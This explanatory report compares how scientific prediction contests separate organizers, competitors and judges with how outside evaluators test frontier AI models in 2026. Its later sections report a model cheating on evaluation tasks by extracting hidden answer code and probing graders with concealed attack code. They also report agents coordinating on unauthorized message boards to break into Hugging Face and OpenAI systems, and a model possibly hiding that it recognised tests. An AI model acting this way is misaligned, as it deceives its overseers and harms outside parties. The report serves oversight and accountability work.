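|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Organizers, from structures that experimenters offer | Anyone, but assessors not in their own category | Outside assessors | Mostly, each round | Assessors |
| CAFASP (automatic structure prediction) | CASP; it used the same targets | Servers, including the organizers' own | A scoring program; in 2002 CASP's assessors judged the models too | The program stayed | Organizers |
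| LiveBench and EVA (the same, all year round) | Nobody; a program picks newly solved structures | Servers, in LiveBench including an organizer's | Scoring programs | No | Organizers, on the web |
| CAPRI (how molecules bind) | Management committee, from structures that experimenters offer | Anyone who registers | A standing team | Rarely | The standing team |
| DREAM (biological data) | Organizers, from unpublished data | Research teams | Assessors who see neither names nor methods | Not specified | Organizers and teams |
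| CAFA (protein function) | Organizers | Research groups | Assessors, by published measures | Not specified | Organizers and participants together |
| CASC (theorem proving) | Organizer | Theorem-proving programs | Agreed rules, with a panel of three researchers | Panel members turn over | Organizer |
| TREC (text search) | NIST, a US government agency | Research groups and companies | People whom NIST hires | NIST decides | NIST |

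### Organizers who entered their own contest

Daniel Fischer of Ben Gurion University started CAFASP in 1998 because CASP tested experts who used programs, while a biologist with a protein to model needed to know which program to use. CAFASP gave CASP's targets to automatic servers. Fischer, Elofsson and Rychlewski explain in *The 2000 Olympic Games of protein structure prediction* (2000) that it also replaced CASP's mix of criteria with a single automatic score that anyone could reproduce. They expected automatic evaluation to stay controversial.

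The organizers had their own programs in the contest. The 2000 list of entrants includes a server from Fischer's university and another on Arne Elofsson's web page. That year the organizers also entered CASP with a prediction that combined the servers' predictions, and only six human groups ranked above it. Every human group could see the servers' predictions before its own deadline, so the organizers had no private advantage in the data.

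*CAFASP3* (Fischer, Rychlewski and colleagues, 2003) reports on the third round, which ran alongside CASP5 in 2002 with more than 60 servers. Before the round began, the organizers announced that they would score models with MaxSub, a program that looks for the largest part of a model that fits over the true structure to within 3.5 ångströms and turns the result into a score from 0 to 1. Three of the five organizers, Fischer, Elofsson and Leszek Rychlewski, had helped to write MaxSub and also entered the competition.

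Because of ties, ten servers held the top seven ranks on the 30 harder targets, and eight of them came from these three organizers' groups. To test how much each rank depended on a single target, the organizers left out one target at a time and gave each server the best rank it reached.

Readers could check the organizers' results against those of CASP's assessors, who judged the same models. Michael Levitt of Stanford ranked human groups and servers together, using CASP's official GDT_TS scores. The table compares his ranking on the harder targets with CAFASP's.

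| Server | Developer | CAFASP's rank, servers only | Levitt's rank, servers and human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ds5 | Fischer (organizer) | 1, tied | 15 |
| robetta | David Baker | 1, tied | 6 |
| Pmodeller3 | Elofsson's group (organizer) | 3, tied | 13 |
| 3ds3 | Fischer (organizer) | 3, tied | 17 |
| raptor | Jinbo Xu and colleagues | 4 | Not among the top servers |
| shgu | Fischer (organizer) | 5 | 22 |
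| arby | Thomas Lengauer's group | 13, tied | 16 |

The organizers' servers stayed near the top when others computed the ranking, so their success was real. But robetta, which had shared first place, now led clearly. Arby moved ahead of two of Fischer's servers, and raptor fell out of the leading group. Fischer and colleagues could not explain the last two changes, though they suspected differences in scoring or file formats. They write that other people's scorings of the same data confirmed the main findings but changed the ranks considerably. An organizer could not have made a bad program win by choosing the measure, but the gaps between the leading servers were small enough that the choice could have decided which of them came first.

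Kevin Karplus of the University of California, Santa Cruz, competed in CAFASP and co-wrote the report on its first round. His *Assessment of SAM-T04 predictions for CASP6* (2005) describes the 2004 round of CAFASP as less important because CASP's assessors now judged servers in the main evaluation. Karplus writes that the only servers entered in CAFASP but not in CASP were those of CAFASP's organizers. If he is right, the programs with the most obvious conflict of interest were the ones that no outside assessor judged. He does not say why their developers stayed out of CASP. He had little reason for resentment, since he blamed his own server's middling place (48th of 85 on the easier targets) on its age.

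### Scoring programs that run all year

A CASP round has too few targets to separate methods that perform about equally well. LiveBench, which Rychlewski led from Poland, sent servers the sequences of new structures as soon as the Protein Data Bank released them. *LiveBench-1* covers six servers, including Fischer's INBGU, and structures released between October 1999 and April 2000. The organizers selected targets by a rule that excluded proteins whose sequence resembled that of a known structure, so they could not favor a method through their choice. But the structures were already public when the servers received the sequences, so the test was blind only if no server had yet incorporated the new structures. A later contest from the same circle of researchers used structures that the Protein Data Bank had not yet released.

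EVA started in June 2000 and split its scoring among three institutions (Eyrich, Martí-Renom and colleagues, 2001, *EVA*). Rockefeller University scored models built from related structures, a Madrid laboratory scored contact predictions, and Columbia University scored everything else. This split did not make the scorers independent. Two of EVA's builders, Burkhard Rost at Columbia and Florencio Pazos in Madrid, had entered servers in CAFASP, in categories that their institutions scored for EVA. If EVA also tested those servers, the developers' own institutions scored them.

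EVA's builders criticized CASP for asking assessors to evaluate about 10,000 predictions in one or two months and for ranking groups on few proteins. They set their own rule for the second problem. Suppose a method gets 75% of a protein's amino acids right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between proteins. The uncertainty in its average over *n* proteins is 10/√*n* points. With 16 proteins, this is 2.5 points, which is too large to distinguish a 75% method from a 73% one. Reducing it to 1 point would take 100 proteins.

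EVA compared methods only on proteins that all of them had predicted, and servers often failed to answer. It had collected more than 30,000 predictions of secondary structure, the local coils and strands in a protein chain, but only 127 chains had a prediction from every method. A set of four methods had 348 chains in common. Dropping a server that often fails to answer gives the others a larger test, so someone still has to decide when to drop one.

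EVA's team later also analyzed the CAFASP3 servers. In *CAFASP3 in the Spotlight of EVA*, Eyrich, Przybylski and colleagues found that the round's targets did not fully represent the proteins that servers face, and showed how careless ranking could mislead in all three categories they studied. EVA, an automatic test run by other people, was therefore a useful check on CAFASP3.

CAMEO, the current successor to these tests, sends servers the sequences that the Protein Data Bank releases each week before the structures. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a complement to CASP. Its developers include the CASP organizer Torsten Schwede and the CASP17 assessor Janani Durairaj.

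### CAPRI's standing judges

Much the same people have continued to evaluate CAPRI. Marc Lensink and Shoshana Wodak were two of the four co-authors of the evaluation for its second meeting (Mendez Giraldez, Leplae and colleagues, 2005). They wrote the fifth evaluation by themselves, in *Docking, scoring, and affinity prediction in CAPRI* (2013), and the seventh with two colleagues in 2019, according to CAPRI's list of publications. Lensink also helped to describe CAPRI's scoring in *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

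The same people also took on organizing. Bonvin (2013) reports in the editorial *Coming to peace with protein complexes?* that Lensink joined the management committee that year and that Wodak replaced Joël Janin in collecting targets. When CAPRI joined CASP15 in 2022, Wodak and Lensink decided which CASP targets CAPRI would use. "Alexandre & Marc", presumably Alexandre Bonvin and Lensink, signed the latest CAPRI announcement, for a round in November 2026. Unlike CASP, CAPRI therefore does not separate the people who choose the problems from those who judge the answers.

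Keeping the same assessment team suits the way CAPRI works. CASP can recruit assessors for one long season every two years, but CAPRI opens a round whenever a laboratory offers a structure, usually two to four times a year with one or a few targets each. Changing the team each round would mean training new assessors for every small batch. It would also let more people see the targets' coordinates before publication, which CAPRI restricts to the assessment team.

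Keeping the same assessors has also kept the evaluation criteria similar from round to round. This makes it easier to trust claims of progress, such as Lensink and Wodak's 2013 conclusion that automatic docking servers had improved significantly and that some by then matched human predictors.

CAPRI doesn't rotate its judges, so a mistaken criterion could last longer there than in CASP, where the next team can drop it. Nobody has measured what CAPRI loses by this. It has some protection, because it hides the predictors' names from the judges, as CASP does, and worked out its criteria with the participants, who also had to approve the new committee members in 2013. For the joint round with CASP15, *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* ranks the groups both by CAPRI's own score and by another measure, DockQ, so readers can see whether the choice of measure mattered.

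### Judges for hire, panels and shared authorship

In TREC, the text-retrieval conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), research groups and companies test search programs on the same documents and queries. NIST runs the test and hires the judges, who read documents that the programs returned and mark each one as relevant to the query or not. Software turns the marks into scores. Each judge makes many small decisions without seeing the resulting ranking, and so has little opportunity to favor a particular entrant. The entrants neither choose nor pay the judges, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat's old audit system. NIST doesn't sell a search engine, so it has less of a conflict of interest in both organizing the test and employing the judges than a company that sold one would.

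CASC, a contest for programs that prove mathematical theorems, requires less judgment of the answers because a program either finds a proof within the time limit or does not. The organizer's influence comes from choosing the problems, categories and time limits. CASC's *Competition Organization* sets a maximum of three organizers, and the contest now has one. The organizer works with a panel of three respected researchers, whose members change over time, and posts the design online about five months ahead. One of the listed principles is to "carefully and gently influence research", which is unusually open about the fact that whoever writes the rules steers the field. Changes are therefore supposed to be small and to leave competitors time to adapt.

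DREAM's organizers have more influence over the answers. *OpenChallenges* recounts that DREAM began with gene networks and has since spread to problems such as predicting how patients or cells respond to drugs. Each new problem needs a definition of a correct answer, and the team that won by guessing the organizers' preferred model showed how much that definition can affect the result.

CAFA's organizers release the sequences of proteins whose function is unknown or only partly known, collect predictions, and then wait for laboratories to discover some of the functions. Leaks are a risk that CASP has to manage, but nobody can leak CAFA's answers because nobody has them when the deadline passes. The organizers also cannot pick targets whose answers would suit a particular method. However, they do not know in advance how many proteins will be usable.

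### Rules on conflicts of interest

The most explicit advice comes from people who have run CAFA. In *Ten Simple Rules for a Community Computational Challenge*, Friedberg, Wass and colleagues (2015) recommend separate groups, "ideally comprising different people", for providing data, organizing, predicting and assessing. They also recommend a steering committee of experts with no stake in the challenge, who meet the organizers regularly and look for faults. CASP's scientific advisory board has a similar function but would not meet this standard, because several of its members build prediction methods. The advice is based on the four researchers' experience as organizers, predictors and assessors, not on a comparison of challenges that did and did not follow it.

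Friedberg and colleagues say assessors should publish their measures early, take comments from participants and release their software. After that, the organizers should keep the rules fixed until the round is over, unless they find a mistake serious enough to make it meaningless or grossly unfair. Small faults can wait for the next round. This protects organizers from competitors who are losing and lobby for a different formula, and stops organizers from changing the formula once they know who would benefit.

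They also suggest letting groups withdraw, or keep their scores unpublished, so that a poor result does not discourage risky methods. This makes the results harder to trust because it invites the selective reporting that DREAM's founders warned about. CASP's 2018 policy on anonymous entrants seems the better compromise because it hid the names of weak groups but not their scores.

The other suggestion is a flagship paper with all the participants as authors. This gives predictors credit and probably helps recruitment, but people seldom judge their own work harshly. CASP leaves the official analysis to its assessors.

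Some medical image-analysis challenges let organizers compete but limit what they can gain. muRegPro, a challenge in aligning medical images, allows its organizers to appear on the leaderboard but not to win awards. A high place on the leaderboard may still matter more to a research group than the award, and the rule does not address what the organizers know about the test data. The organizers also plan to write the summary paper, with members of the top five teams as co-authors, and ask participants not to discuss the challenge's results until that paper is out. An organizer with an entry would therefore help write the first published discussion of its own result. Friedberg and colleagues' rule is simpler to apply, because readers do not have to work out which advantages remain.

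### What a scoring rule can do and what needs a judge

Competitions can use a published rule to compute scores, rank entrants and estimate whether chance explains a gap between them. They can also use one to select problems, as LiveBench did. It matters less who does these tasks, because anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. Levitt's ranking shows that this check is possible even when the organizers have competed.

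Choosing the rule takes judgment. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two models whose average distances from their true structures are similar, at 13.97 and 13.11 ångströms. The average distance slightly favors the second model, even though it has only 18 amino acids in the right place and the first has 78. MaxSub gives the first model 0.37 and the second 0. But MaxSub also gave zero to most models of the hardest targets, so the organizers had to add a second evaluation with another program, MAMMOTH. Announcing a rule in advance prevents people from bending it later, but it also locks in the rule's flaws.

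Competitions also need people when the answer is in doubt or when an absurd result gets a high score. In CASP16, for example, structure providers found improbable knots in the leading RNA models. TREC's judges have to read the documents because relevance depends on meaning.

Judges with no entry of their own can make much of this judgment before entries arrive, by choosing and publishing the measure. A program can then apply it, and the judges can comment on what the measure missed without changing the ranking. CAFASP published its measure early and used a program for scoring, but competitors had written the measure.

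## Who sets the test, runs it and reports it when a frontier AI system is evaluated?

In CASP, competitors do not choose their judges or approve what the judges publish. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often do both when outsiders test their models. This is mainly because an outside tester, or third-party evaluator, has to run the model, and before release the model exists only on the developer's computers, so the developer can set conditions. A CASP group runs its own program and submits the predictions, so nobody else needs to run it.

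### From the invitation to the system card

Testing of a frontier AI system usually begins with the developer deciding which evaluators to invite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, OpenAI gave early access to at least two, METR and Apollo Research, which both study whether AI systems might act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

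OpenAI also decided what METR would see. It provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for outside testers and answered its questionnaire about risks.

METR wrote the tests, ran them and chose how to score them, and it took no payment. METR saw the raw results, and OpenAI could in principle have recorded the same exchanges with the model because it ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report (METR, 2026) before METR could publish it. The report appeared on 26 June, the day OpenAI launched the model.

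The sequence ends with the system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one at the launch and another on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The government therefore influenced the release, which CASP's assessors cannot do because they judge predictions that groups have already made.

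Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three other weaknesses of testing a finished model just before release. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo argues that evaluators need to work inside the developer, an arrangement called embedded evaluation that would also give Apollo more work.

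### Four evaluators and their terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Developers do give it model access and free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, so they benefit it beyond the evaluations.

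METR's list of its model evaluations, which contains 15 reports since March 2023, gives a rough idea of how much its work depends on developers' consent. METR prepared 12 of the reports in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, and no company cooperated on them. An evaluator can test such a model without the developer's permission, but only after its release. Google and Meta do not appear on the list, although both took part in a separate METR exercise in early 2026. They may have declined to have a model evaluated, or METR may never have asked.

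Apollo Research began a pilot with OpenAI in November 2026, in which a team of six is to work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

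Apollo is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumor, but an employee's warning could stay private if no document supports it.

Apollo has also been a research partner of OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their earlier projects included stress-testing OpenAI's training to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. One question in the new pilot is whether training encourages a model to undermine human control, so Apollo may be judging methods it helped study. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and AI companies could become its customers.

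The other two evaluators belong to governments, so taxpayers pay for their tests. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that runs the TREC search contests. In August 2024 CAISI, then under a different name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company and published the results under their own names.

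The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details. It has also reported problems in its own tests. METR, in its work on the Hugging Face incident, cites a report by the institute on unsanctioned behavior by AI agents during cybersecurity testing.

A government institute does not lose income when it annoys a developer, but governments have their own interests. When CAISI published an unfavorable evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that the US leads in AI.

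Staff have moved between developers and all of these bodies, except perhaps Apollo. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of an organization founded by Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the American institute. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. CASP's assessors also come from the field they judge, in both cases because few other people have the skills.

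Companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's rules for its November pilots, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before they take a job that would create a conflict.

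### GPT-5.6 Sol and three possible scores

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid attack code in its intermediate submissions to find out how the tests would check its work.

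METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the score depended heavily on its choice.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

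CASP's organizers cancel a target when its answer leaks, which resembles the middle row. This works because a round has about a hundred targets and few leaks. A similar approach left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the top of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote the tasks, ran them and chose the scoring rule, so nobody else could overrule it. It responded by publishing all three numbers and calling none of them robust.

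METR therefore relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached "Critical", the highest level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework, for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model had not reached even the lower "High" level in that category. METR's published conclusion is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

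OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because a company that detects and reports open misbehavior would probably also notice something worse. Apollo's tests gave some reason for doubt. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol wrote far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without writing this down. METR warned that fewer visible problems in a future model could mean that the model had learned to hide them.

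OpenAI's approval of the text seems to have changed little. METR had an informal understanding that reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR also wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

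### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

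OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions from an earlier METR proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. This was a fair question, since many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

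OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or the fixes it planned.

The original plan gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI twice invited them back for two more days after their draft reports raised questions about the data. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

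The return visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, which would tend to pick out the attackers. For the third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board. Before the third visit they had also believed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, but it was an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

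The investigators could not question the unreleased model that carried out most of the activity, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, using about $400,000 in free credits. METR found that the agents made errors the team did not catch for some time, and expects that others remain. Sol was also under investigation, having produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. A CASP assessor would be in a similar position if one of the competitors' programs did the first round of judging. METR does not report any sign that Sol favored itself.

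The public report gave the main findings in METR's words. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

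OpenAI gave feedback beyond these removals, and METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response before publishing it. OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it before publication.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens. Anthropic measured and supplied the data, such as benchmark scores and figures on computing power and staff, and METR interpreted them.

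METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytic choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR reported the whole range, as Silberzahn and colleagues advised in the soccer study.

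Few outsiders could check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

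Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the danger that worried METR. This is plausible, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

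METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could compare the public report with a private version because it had inside access, and it found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

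### What developers can remove

Each developer negotiates terms with each evaluator, and the terms can differ greatly even between the same two parties. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, partly overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. In that case, the evaluators could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

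METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR released, but METR says the companies had no editorial control.

| Evaluation in 2026 | What the developer could hold back | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
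| METR, four companies, February to March | Non-public evidence | Whether anything important was missing |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Conclusions that relied on non-public information; OpenAI had to approve the text | That OpenAI had this power |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Everything except a broad summary | Not what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident, July to August | Any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether anything important was missing |
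| METR, Anthropic's rate of progress, August to October | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo, OpenAI pilot, from November | Confidential information, but not because a finding was unfavorable | How the redactions affected its conclusions |

CASP's target providers may also keep data confidential after a round, but no competitor decides what the assessors may write about them.

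### Dependence on goodwill

Critics argue that evaluators who rely on a developer for access will avoid offending it. METR partly confirmed this in its report on the Hugging Face incident, where it wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. Its concern was partly for the public, which would learn less if companies stopped inviting outsiders, but this concern softens a report whatever the motive behind it.

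The criticism grew on 16 November, when OpenAI announced pilots with the research organizations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

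Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance, which helps those who already know whom to ask for.

Goodfire's role looks the least like an independent assessor's. It studies what happens inside AI models, and the main audience for its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal counts in favor of Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

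One reply from evaluators is that less would be known without these arrangements. Anthropic makes the developer's case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who can publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Evaluators also respond by being open about the limits of their work. Apollo regards its right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI, and METR now puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports.

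The evaluators have also published unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported this. METR had seen additional non-public material but did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out. Anthropic invited METR back in August and announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's.

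This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because a company that would react badly to criticism may never have invited an evaluator. Readers also cannot know what METR would have written about Hugging Face if it had not needed to consider future invitations.

The nearest comparison is the experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them. AI developers choose METR but do not pay it, so the experiment cannot show whether removing payment is enough when the party under test still chooses its evaluator. METR has published doubts about its own numbers, which is very unlike the conduct of the Gujarat auditors. The more likely problem is that an evaluator words its findings gently or does not ask for more.

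### The same roles in CASP and in AI evaluation

The table compares CASP's roles with the way developers and evaluators divided the work in the 2026 cases.

| Role in CASP | Who holds it in CASP | Who holds it when outsiders evaluate a frontier AI model | Which roles merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target provider | Laboratories that solve structures | The evaluator, for its own tests; the developer, for internal data and incident records | Provider with judge, or provider with the party under test |
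| Organizer | A standing committee | The developer, which invites the evaluator and sets dates and access; the two agree on the scope | Organizer with the party under test |
| Prediction Center | A university data office | The evaluator, using the developer's servers; at Anthropic, the developer supplied the scores | Scorer with judge, or scorer with the party under test |
| Predictor | Competing research groups | The developer | – |
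| Assessor | Outside scientists whom the organizers choose, mostly new each round | An evaluator whom the developer chooses, often the same one for years | Judge with provider and scorer |
| Keeper of the predictors' names | The Prediction Center, until the assessors have ranked the groups | Nobody; the evaluator knows whose model it is testing | The role disappears |
| Funder | Mainly a US government agency; Google DeepMind in 2025 | Donors for METR, with free tokens from developers; taxpayers for the government institutes | Partly, funder with the party under test |
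| Publisher | A scientific journal, after peer review | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions; the developer, in its system card | Publisher with judge, and with the party under test |

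## What do laws, standards and company commitments require of independent evaluators?

In 2026 METR, Apollo and the other evaluators negotiated separately with each developer over what the evaluators could see and publish. Governments and companies have since adopted rules that will settle some of these terms in advance. Under nearly all of these rules the developer still picks its own evaluator, and none requires it to change evaluators.

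| Instrument | Who appoints the evaluator | What counts as independent | Must evaluators change? | What becomes public | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | No | Summaries, where the Code calls for them | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay does not depend on the result | No | The audit report, after the developer's redactions | Law; audits start in 2028 |
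| California AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | No relationship likely to impair judgment; no auditing of one's own work | No | Details of the auditor, not its reports | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from organizations that the state approves | No operational or management dependence | No | The state's criteria | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
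| White House accord | The company | Not defined | No | Nothing specified | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Negotiated case by case | No | Reports, after redaction | Voluntary; under way |

### The European code and the powers behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted for the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

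A developer that signs this chapter agrees to have outside evaluators test its models for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests. It may skip outside testing for a risk if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one already assessed. It may also skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organizations can do this work, so developers may have to use the second exception fairly often.

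Signatories also agree not to store or analyze evaluators' inputs to a model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the test questions. The evaluators' findings go to the Commission's AI Office as part of a longer report on the model, and the public may get only a summary.

The AI Act goes further than the Code on appointing evaluators. If a developer's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the rules in the table, only the European ones are backed by a public body that can appoint evaluators the developer did not choose.

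### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

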